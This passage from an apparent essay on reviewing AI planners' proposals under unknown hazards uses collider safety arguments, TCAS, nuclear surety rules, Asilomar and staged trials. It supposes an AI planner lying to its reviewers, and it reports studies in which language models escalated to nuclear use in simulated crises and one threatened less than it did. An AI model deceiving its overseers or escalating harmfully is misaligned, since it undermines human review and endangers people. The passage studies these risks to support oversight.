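A similar question arose about particle colliders, with less known physics to help answer it. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collide particles at very high energies. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or trigger the decay of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. They also feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

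Nobody could calculate these risks directly with much confidence, because the theories gave very different predictions. The safety reviews instead relied heavily on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) points out that some of these collisions have more energy than any at the LHC. If such collisions were dangerous, they should already have destroyed many of the bodies that astronomers can still see.

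The reasoning can be put as a calculation. Let p be the chance that one collision causes a disaster, and suppose that N natural collisions have occurred without one. The chance of such a run is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each collision has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that N natural collisions cause none is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/N. No such disaster has been observed, so we can be fairly confident that p is smaller than that. A collider that produces n similar collisions then has a total risk of at most about 3n/N. With made-up figures of 10²⁴ natural and 10¹⁵ artificial collisions, the limit is three in a billion.

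This calculation isn't specific to strangelets or black holes, so it would apply equally to a danger nobody had thought of. That makes it better suited to unknown hazards than the ignition report, which needed a list of reactions. Critics questioned its two assumptions, that the natural collisions are at least as dangerous as the artificial ones and that people would have noticed a disaster.

### Whether the collisions were similar enough

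A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it creates moves fast. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so what they create can move slowly. A fast strangelet might break up or pass through the Moon harmlessly, while a slow one might settle in the Earth and grow. The Moon's survival is therefore weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it first appears.

Arnon Dar and colleagues dealt with this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. They argued that magnetic fields would slow any strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and dangerous ones would make stars explode. They used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year at RHIC.

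*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes ways in which empirical bounds could fail to rule out dangerous strangelets. Calculating the bounds requires assumptions about how fast strangelets would move, how stable they would be and how they would interact with nuclei. Kent adds that these problems don't affect the theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets don't exist or that RHIC could not produce them.

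The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* accepts that strangelets with specially chosen properties could evade the bounds, but argues that there is no physical reason to expect those properties and that evading a bound doesn't make a disaster any more likely. This is fair, because a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if several unlikely things were all true, including that stable strange matter exists, that negatively charged strangelets are stable enough, that RHIC can make them, and that they survive long enough to start a runaway reaction.

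How much error a bound can tolerate also matters. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent points out that a risk 10⁸ times higher than the calculated limit would probably destroy the Earth within five years. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, so the higher risk would be 0.2 per year, and the chance of surviving five years would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even a factor of 100 million is not an ample margin if an assumption fails completely.

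### Whether survivors can rely on having survived

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different problem in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. People can only observe a planet that has survived. If natural collisions destroyed 99% of a million inhabited planets, the inhabitants of the remaining 10,000 would all find their own planet intact, just as they would if collisions were harmless. So we can't tell from the Earth's survival whether collisions are dangerous.

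Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the argument by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, few planets would last long, and most observers would live relatively early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed too late for frequent disasters to be likely. They calculated that the risk from accelerators is less than 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier bound. But Ord and colleagues note that this result depends on a complex model of how often planets form, and on reasoning about observers that could itself be wrong.

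The objection is weaker for disasters that stay in one place. If black holes were swallowing distant stars, people on Earth would survive to see the stars disappear. The objection is strongest for the decay of empty space, because the first sign of it would also kill everyone who could record it. The same problem applies to a plan that could kill all its reviewers without warning, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than they might think.

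### When the safety argument may be wrong

These corrections suggest a general point about very small risk estimates. An expert who calculates a risk has assumed that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues make the assumption explicit. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The table shows the overall risk and how it changes when somebody improves the calculation or the argument.

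| | Calculated risk | Chance of a flawed argument | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Lower calculated risk | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| More reliable argument | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | About 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The overall risk in the original report is a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the calculated risk to 10⁻⁴⁰ would therefore barely change the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, spoke of probabilities even lower than 10⁻⁴⁰.

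The true flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The argument by Dar's group took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk the group calculated.

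The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and that the argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They think nobody should assume it is that low without a substantive argument. The RHIC review's reply seems to me to begin such an argument, because a mistake in a bound does not create strangelets, but it doesn't include a number.

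One might object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither reply settles what to do about plans that have a conceivable mechanism for disaster and a small but unknown probability of causing it, which will be common in new science.

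For an AI system's plan, A has to include the planner's honesty. Suppose the planner reports a one in a billion chance that the pipe coating will poison people. The reviewers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the planner is mistaken or lying, and a one in ten chance of harm if so. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and it would barely change if the planner reported an even smaller chance. It depends almost entirely on how much the reviewers trust the planner.

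### Building an argument that doesn't rely on one source

To reduce the chance that its argument fails, a safety case should not depend on a theory that the experiment might refute, as the LHC's black hole review shows. Early safety claims assumed that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and some physicists had proposed using the LHC to test whether it existed.

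Steven Giddings and Mangano therefore gave an argument with fallbacks. They first argued that several theories predict that black holes would evaporate rapidly. If those theories are wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge, so ordinary bodies would stop them and any danger would already be apparent. If that is wrong too, black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or quickly destroy dense stars that astronomers still observe. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each part covers some of the cases where the previous part fails.

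If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that they share, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000. Three arguments from the same planner might all rely on the same mistaken theory, or the planner might have a reason to deceive in all of them. Most of the LHC's reviewers worked at CERN, which raises a milder version of this concern. Outsiders could still check their reasoning against published observations of stars, as critics such as Kent did for RHIC.

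### Which AI plans allow an independent bound

Reviewers need not trust a planner that suggests a bound if they can check the bound using observations and laws they already have good reason to believe. This is an important exception to the argument that approval depends entirely on trust, but it helps with some plans much more than others.

A harsher version of the planned experiment may already have happened in nature. Suppose the planner wanted to spread a mineral powder that rivers already wash into the sea in far larger quantities. The reviewers could use the rivers as evidence, much as physicists used cosmic rays, provided they checked that the ships would not release finer grains or higher concentrations than the rivers do. The catalyst in the earlier example is a new material, so it has no such record, and CFCs had none either.

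Reviewers may also be able to use a well-tested law to put an upper limit on the damage. The pipe coating, for example, can't release more material than it contains. If a household has 50 grams of coating and uses a million litres of water over ten years, any breakdown product made only from the coating can average at most 50 micrograms per litre. That would be reassuring for most substances, but not for one as toxic as arsenic, and the concentration could be far above the average if the coating released most of the product in a single month. The reviewers would at least know how toxic the unknown product would have to be to cause harm.

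The same law helps less with a catalyst, because the reaction doesn't use it up. A single gram can keep changing seawater until the catalyst breaks down or stops working. The quantity released hardly limits the effect of an organism that copies itself. Reviewers will therefore find independent bounds most easily for plans that resemble something in nature or whose effect is limited by a quantity they can measure.

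### What a machine-checked proof can settle

In mathematics, reviewers sometimes don't need to trust the planner. By 2026, AI systems were producing new mathematical results, some with formal proofs in languages such as Lean. A small program checks that every step of such a proof follows from the previous ones by permitted rules. A mathematician who can't follow the proof can still accept the theorem if they trust the checker and have made sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If an AI system supplies only an ordinary written proof, somebody still has to check it for mistakes.

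A proof about a physical plan settles less because, like a simulator, it takes the laws f as given. Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and a correct calculation (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Suppose these are 99%, 95% and 99.9%. The argument then has about a 93.96% chance of being sound. A machine-checked proof could raise the last figure, for the calculation, to almost 100%, but the total would only rise to about 94.05%. The proof would help far more if the calculation were the least reliable part, as it may well be in complicated software.

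Theories can fail even when they look secure. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms it from inside. A computer could have checked his arithmetic without finding the mistake. Similarly, if a model of the Castle Bravo bomb had left out lithium-7, a computer could have confirmed a valid proof that the yield would be 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

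## Strategic plans, where other people respond

People affected by an AI system's plan in trade, diplomacy or war may find out about the plan and change what they do, whereas a pipe coating breaks down the same way whatever anyone thinks of it.

Suppose a country has 3 million tonnes of wheat in store, uses 0.5 million tonnes a month, and expects its next harvest in five months. An AI planner proposes sending 0.3 million tonnes to an ally in exchange for fertiliser. The reviewers require that shops not run out of flour before the harvest. If nobody changes their behaviour, the plan passes with 0.2 million tonnes to spare. But people who hear about the deal may worry about a shortage and stock up. If every household buys an extra week's supply, the country will have less than 0.1 million tonnes left at the harvest. If every household buys two extra weeks' supply, the shops will run out before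 the harvest.

Nobody in this example wants a shortage. Leveson describes a similar effect in air travel, where each aircraft takes the best route for itself and they all arrive at a popular airport at the same time.

### A constraint that must hold for every response

Let R(p) be the set of responses that other people might make to a plan p. A response r can be a whole sequence of actions by several groups, or no reaction at all. The plan avoids every loss in L if

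f(p, r) ∉ L, for every r in R(p)

This test applies the earlier definition of a hazard to plans and treats other people's responses as part of the environment. Reviewers can check only the responses they foresee, denoted K(p). A dangerous response missing from K(p) has the same effect as a hazard missing from the list.

Missing responses are more worrying than missing kinds of weather. Reviewers can use old weather records to judge a new plan because the weather doesn't depend on the plan. But R(p) does, so a novel strategy may provoke responses that nobody has seen.

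A rival may also look for the response that does the most damage. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a plan and only one leads to a loss. The chance of a loss is 0.1% if people respond at random, but close to 100% if a rival wants the loss and can find that response.

Reviewers can't fix this by considering everything a rival could physically do, because they would then have to reject every option. A nuclear power could respond to the wheat deal with a missile attack, but it could also attack if the country did nothing. As with other worst-case environments, the reviewers need a reason to leave a response out. They might consider only responses that the plan makes possible or gives somebody a new reason to choose. That would exclude the missile attack and include the hoarding, but it requires reviewers to understand what other people want and believe.

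### Why an authorised nuclear strike violates none of the four hazards

The four hazards that the US Department of Defense sets for nuclear weapons leave out other countries' responses. Suppose an AI system advises a president to destroy one enemy base with a small nuclear weapon, as a warning. The president gives the order and the weapon works as designed. The enemy fires several weapons in return, the exchange grows, and millions of people die. The table compares the president's strike with Leveson's list.

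| Hazard | What happened in the example |
|---|---|
| A weapon that is jettisoned or in an accident produces a nuclear yield | There was no accident |
| Somebody deliberately arms or launches a weapon without proper orders | The president ordered the launch |
| A weapon is armed or launched inadvertently | The launch was intentional |
| Security is inadequate | Nobody without authority reached the weapon |

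The current version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), makes the president the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, so an order from the president would not normally count as unauthorised. It also replaces the vague fourth hazard with unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". In the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official says the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The update covers digital threats but still does not list escalation as a hazard.

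The list omits escalation because the system boundary includes only the weapons and the people who build, store and handle them. Those people can control locks, fuses and procedures, but not the president's decisions or the enemy's, so the list is sensible for a weapons producer. The third criterion for a hazard also excludes authorised use, because the weapons exist so that a president can use them or threaten to.

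A reviewer of strategic plans would have to draw the boundary more widely. Leveson's analysis of NASA's management after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a precedent. It defined the hazard as "Poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss". The word "poor" is as vague as "unsafe", but the analysis makes it specific through constraints on how people decide, such as a requirement that they make technical decisions about safety independently of cost and schedule. Similar constraints could apply to a president and their advisers.

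The enemy would still be outside the boundary, since no reviewer has authority over both sides. The hazard therefore has to be a state that the reviewer's own side can avoid and that some enemy response would turn into a loss, such as "the plan leaves a rival expecting to lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them first". Reviewers can list this hazard because strategists have studied nuclear crises for decades, but a new strategy might frighten a rival in a way that nobody has studied.

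The 2024 rules also limit the environments, requiring protection against inadvertent launch in "all normal and credible abnormal environments". Engineers can use tests and past accidents to decide which fires and crashes are credible. There is much less evidence about which responses to a nuclear strike are credible, because no country has used nuclear weapons against another nuclear power.

### When a safety measure meets another controller

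Adding a safety measure to a plan may create new hazards if somebody else is trying to control the same thing. TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, can advise pilots to climb or descend. Leveson lists six hazards that its designers considered, all of which TCAS could cause or contribute to. They include a near collision, a manoeuvre into the ground, and interference with an air traffic controller's safety instructions. One constraint was that TCAS must not cause a near collision that would not have occurred without it.

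On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* explains that the air traffic controller was working at two positions and busy with another aircraft, so he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At almost the same time, TCAS advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

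The two aircraft collided 31 seconds after the Tupolev's crew acknowledged the controller's second instruction, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records 71 deaths.

Either TCAS or the air traffic controller might have prevented the collision alone. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. If so, TCAS contributed to the kind of accident its constraint was meant to prevent.

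The investigators also found that international rules on how pilots should respond to these advisories were ambiguous, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. MiGFlug says the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over the controller.

A priority rule works in aviation because pilots and controllers follow a common set of rules, which rival countries often lack. Suppose two navies want to avoid a clash near an island, and each has an AI planner. Each planner proposes sailing around the side it predicts the other navy will leave free, and both plans use the same side. Reviewers of either plan might find nothing wrong with it, because it would be safe if the other navy took the predicted course. Rivals can agree on rules to prevent this, but somebody has to foresee the conflict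 first, and in aviation the clear rule came only after 71 people had died.

### Why unfamiliar moves are safe in Go

An unfamiliar strategy is much less dangerous when the rules limit what can go wrong. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, it made a move so unusual that some expert commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, but if the move had been a mistake, the worst result would have been a loss.

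The rules of Go specify every legal response, what each response does to the board, and what counts as losing. In the notation above, everyone knows R(p), f and L. Nobody can examine every possible continuation, so a player may well fail to foresee a strong reply. But that reply can only lead to a loss that is already in L.

The rules of diplomacy don't limit responses in this way. A rival might cut an undersea cable, arrest visiting business people, or do something no country has done before, which could cause a loss that the reviewers never considered. So although AlphaGo's success is evidence that an AI system can find good moves that experts don't understand, it doesn't show that reviewers can safely approve such moves in diplomacy.

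### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have used language models to simulate crises between countries. As in Go, the players choose from a fixed list of actions, but the outcomes include wars.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The simulations began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Even a country that took only one action a day could follow any of 27¹⁴ (about 10²⁰) sequences, too many for reviewers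 to check one by one.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, came closest to testing guidance written in advance. They reran the scenario with no initial conflict, using the small model Mistral-7B. The simulation scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for nuclear escalation, and the average score without guidance was 6.37. Instructing the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced the average to 2.76, a fall of 57%. A short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Making the model's output less random reduced it by up to 48%.

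With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in ten runs, compared with about six in ten runs without it. This is encouraging, but ten runs can't rule out a substantial risk. If a quarter of all runs contained a nuclear action, the chance of seeing none in ten would be about 6%. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which seems too strong a conclusion from one small model.

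### Responses that the players failed to predict

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and longer confrontations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players predicted the other's next action, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

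At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Responses also changed sharply with the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used at least tactical nuclear weapons, and it won six of eight against the others. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign.

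The list of options available to Gemini included a nuclear attack from the start, but Gemini still failed to predict this response. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they base K(p) on how a rival behaved under less pressure.

This game also shows why a limit on a planner's own actions may not prevent a loss. GPT-5.2 described its attack as strictly limited to military targets. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more extreme one, and this rule turned the attack into all-out nuclear war. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but attributes it to the accident rule in the main text.) A constraint against ordering all-out war would have allowed the attack GPT-5.2 chose, whereas a constraint on the outcome would have required a reviewer to consider accidents as well as the enemy's response.

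The games are a limited guide to real crises. The countries were fictional, every game had a winner, and no people played for comparison. Deadlines appeared only in some scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

### Different results from single questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions and got a very different result. They put 151 scenarios, with variations, to eight models and asked each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

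Part of the difference from Payne's 95% comes from what the studies counted. A game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the situations, since a player in a long game has to respond to an opponent and may be facing defeat. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so a model that rarely chooses nuclear weapons in single questions may still use them in a long crisis.

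The answers also varied between runs. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to a question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A reviewer who simulated a rival's response only once could easily get an unrepresentative answer.

To check whether their options had left anything out, Jensen and colleagues also added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions. In arms control, where the options were to cooperate or not, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. Experts in international relations had written the options, so even people who know a field well can leave out an obvious response. The omission did not always matter much, since across the whole sample at least one of two experts could usually match the model's proposal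 to the answer it usually gave. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that nobody would use these models in practice by asking multiple-choice questions.

### What simulations can add to a review

These experiments suggest that advice given in advance can make a model less aggressive on average. None of them had a reviewer check plans against a constraint and reject any plan for which some response led to a loss, so they don't show whether that kind of constraint would work. The responses also came from language models, and people may respond differently. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

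Reviewers could still use simulations to add responses to K(p). They would need to let the simulated rivals propose their own actions, because a fixed list can't produce a response that its writers left out. If a simulated rival found a damaging response that real people might plausibly make, the reviewers would have good reason to change or reject the plan. If it found none, that would be weaker evidence of safety, especially if the real rival had a more capable AI system than the one simulating it.

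## Approving a plan in stages and revising the hazard list

Reviewers who can't complete a hazard list can still limit the damage from the hazards they missed. They can approve a plan for small-scale use first, watch for anything unexpected, and allow wider use only as evidence of safety accumulates. If something goes wrong, they add it to the list and derive a new constraint from it. For the hypothetical pipe coating, they might start with 300 houses in one town instead of a million across the country.

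A trial can reveal a hazard that nobody's theory predicts. The reviewers can notice that people in the coated houses are falling ill without knowing the chemistry of the coating. But they need to decide what to watch, how long to wait, and what to do if they see signs of harm.

### Turning assumptions into warnings

Leveson and Thomas describe a procedure for deciding which leading indicators to watch. These are signs of rising risk that appear before an accident. They derive the indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety controls, an idea they adapted from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. Companies have often looked for indicators that would work anywhere, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of minor incidents, but these have not proved particularly effective.

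The analyst first writes down the assumption behind each requirement. For example, the designers of the collision avoidance system TCAS required it to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might become this dense by 1990 and would get no denser for 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody has to check it as traffic grows.

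The analyst then chooses how to protect each assumption. A shaping action helps keep it true, as when engineers add a drying agent to prevent corrosion. A hedging action prepares for its failure, as an automatic shutdown system does. A signpost is a future event that triggers a new check, such as a decision to let aircraft fly closer together.

Finally, the analyst records how and when someone will check the assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. In an example from a Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018), the assumption is that two pilots will switch off their flight directors, the displays that show each of them how to steer, together. If one stays on, the pilot who is flying may misunderstand what the automatic throttle is doing and pull the nose up at too low a speed. An analyst can check the assumption by comparing the two settings in recorded flight data.

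For the pipe coating, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coating stays on the pipe | Weigh sample sections of pipe | Every three months | Stop new installations |
| It adds nothing new to the water | Compare water from coated and uncoated houses for any unfamiliar substance | Every month | Supply other water and identify the substance |
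| Water stays below 60 °C | Read sensors in the pipes | Continuously | Inspect the affected pipes |
| Builders use it only in water pipes | Audit sales and installations | Before each new stage | Suspend sales |

The second check is the most useful for unlisted hazards because it doesn't require anyone to name the poison in advance.

Leveson and Thomas recommend setting the actions beforehand because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their goals. They add that an independent organisation may need to do the checking, rather than managers under pressure to finish the project.

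The collision at Überlingen shows how long a failed assumption can go unnoticed. The designers of the control system assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflicted with a controller's. The first assumption had been false at night for some time, and the second had long been false at the airline involved, where apparently nobody checked that the training took place. Either false assumption could have served as a warning before the accident.

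People must also act on the result of a check. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical plant accident that closely matches the one at Moerdijk and argue that the first of two earlier explosions should have made the company question its belief that the catalyst was inert. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had disproved the assumption that its O-ring seals would fail independently, but nobody updated the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

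This procedure can't monitor an assumption that nobody has written down. The case of CFCs suggests that broad assumptions about where a material goes and how long it lasts are worth recording even when nobody knows why they might matter.

### Known and unknown scenarios in vehicle testing

Makers of automated cars also have to look for dangers they haven't thought of. A car's software can work as designed and still misidentify what is in front of it. A standard for this problem, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), divides driving scenarios into four areas.

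| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: reduce by improving the car or restricting its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: not used in the standard | Area 3: reduce by searching and testing |

When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers then try to make it harmless, which moves it to Area 1. In one of the standard's examples, a car parks itself while a large object sticks out of the open boot. Engineers can allow automatic parking only when the boot is closed. In another, the software detects a skateboarder as a pedestrian but rejects the detection because a pedestrian could not move that fast. A separate braking system that doesn't use the same reasoning can prevent a collision.

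The full standard, ISO 21448 (2022), adds a monitoring stage after customers start using the system. It also describes validation targets, such as completing an endurance run of a set number of hours without any hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the approach as requiring carmakers to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown hazardous one.

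Nobody can measure Area 3 directly, and ISO calls the areas a mental model. Carmakers can estimate the risk from it by driving test cars on the roads their customers will use and counting how often something new goes wrong. If new problems become rare, the remaining risk is probably falling, at least until the roads or the software change. Under the standard, engineers should minimise Area 3 with "an acceptable level of effort", so they have to judge how much searching is enough.

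This approach suits driving because testers can recognise a collision or a near miss. They mostly discover new ways that known hazards can arise, which STPA would call loss scenarios. Reviewers of the pipe coating have a harder job because they may not recognise the harm when it happens, and they have no equivalent of existing roads on which to find conditions to test.

### Recombinant DNA from 1974

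Biologists used a staged approach in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the new DNA might make a harmless bacterium cause disease, or how well the bacterium would survive if it escaped from a laboratory.

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause in certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975, scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards.

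The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is unusually open about how little its authors knew. They expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and to improve with experience. Their main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels:

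| Level of risk | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that people can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that probably won't become more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
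| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory |

Each level added to the precautions of the one before. The weakened bacteria were especially important because they offered protection even if the physical barriers failed. Berg and colleagues thought such bacteria could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers rigorously test how weak the bacteria were before relying on them.

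They deferred some experiments altogether. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. They limited the volume because they judged large operations riskier than small ones. They planned to start with stricter standards than might prove necessary, study the unanswered questions, and raise or lower the standards, meeting each year to reassess them.

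In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the conference's rules served as a model for them. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s and had removed many restrictions by the early 1980s, as tests and experience showed no special danger in most of the work.

Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that people sometimes cite the meeting as a success in which scientists identified a new technology's dangers and acted early. Some critics think the precautions were much stricter than the danger justified and delayed useful research. Others object that the scientists who wrote the rules were the ones who wanted to do the experiments, and that they concentrated on accidents and left out deliberate misuse and wider ethical questions.

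The group's makeup also affected its technical judgements. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists generally did not study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They called for joint research with people who did, particularly before any large-scale use. Reviewers of an AI system's plan would probably also need help from outside the plan's field.

The experiments might have been harmless without the precautions, so the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show that the precautions worked. But in 1975 the scientists didn't know whether the experiments were dangerous. Starting strictly and relaxing later was reasonable because a mistake might have caused an epidemic, while waiting would delay some research.

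The approach was practical partly because biologists could begin with small cultures of weakened bacteria and had some idea of what to look for. Infection and ecological disruption were familiar harms, although nobody knew whether the new organisms would cause them.

### What a clean trial can rule out

The calculation that put an upper bound on the risk from particle colliders also applies to trials. If the coating causes no harm in n houses, and the houses are independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm in each house is about 3/n. With 300 harmless trials, the upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm in all 300 houses.

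A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a product that will go into a million houses, since it allows harm in 10,000 of them. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a trial in 300 houses would have only about a 3% chance of revealing any harm, and the full programme would harm about 100 households.

Stages help because each one exposes a limited number of people before the next decision. After n harmless trials, suppose the reviewers approve k × n more houses. At the upper bound, the expected number of harmed households in the new stage is

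(3 / n) × (k × n) = 3k

At this bound, the reviewers should expect at most about three harmed households if they add as many houses as they have already tested, and at most about 30 if they add ten times as many. These figures are the same whether they have tested 300 houses or 30,000.

Expanding a plan this cautiously takes time. If the reviewers only double the total at each stage, they need 12 stages to get from 300 houses to more than a million. The rollout takes 12 years if each stage lasts one year, and 120 years if each has to last ten years to reveal slow chemical changes.

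The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. The 300 houses might all be in a cold town with soft water, while the coating breaks down in warm, hard water. Coatings in houses on the same water supply may also fail together, so testing 300 of them can give little more information than testing one. If the planner changes the coating after a trial, the earlier results may no longer apply.

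Some hazards also appear only after a plan has run for a long time. A coating that starts to release poison after ten years will pass any one-year trial, however many houses the trial includes. Chemists could heat samples to make them age faster, but they would be assuming that heat speeds up the same reactions that happen in a house. Regulators require some long-term studies of drugs after approval because some side effects also take years to appear.

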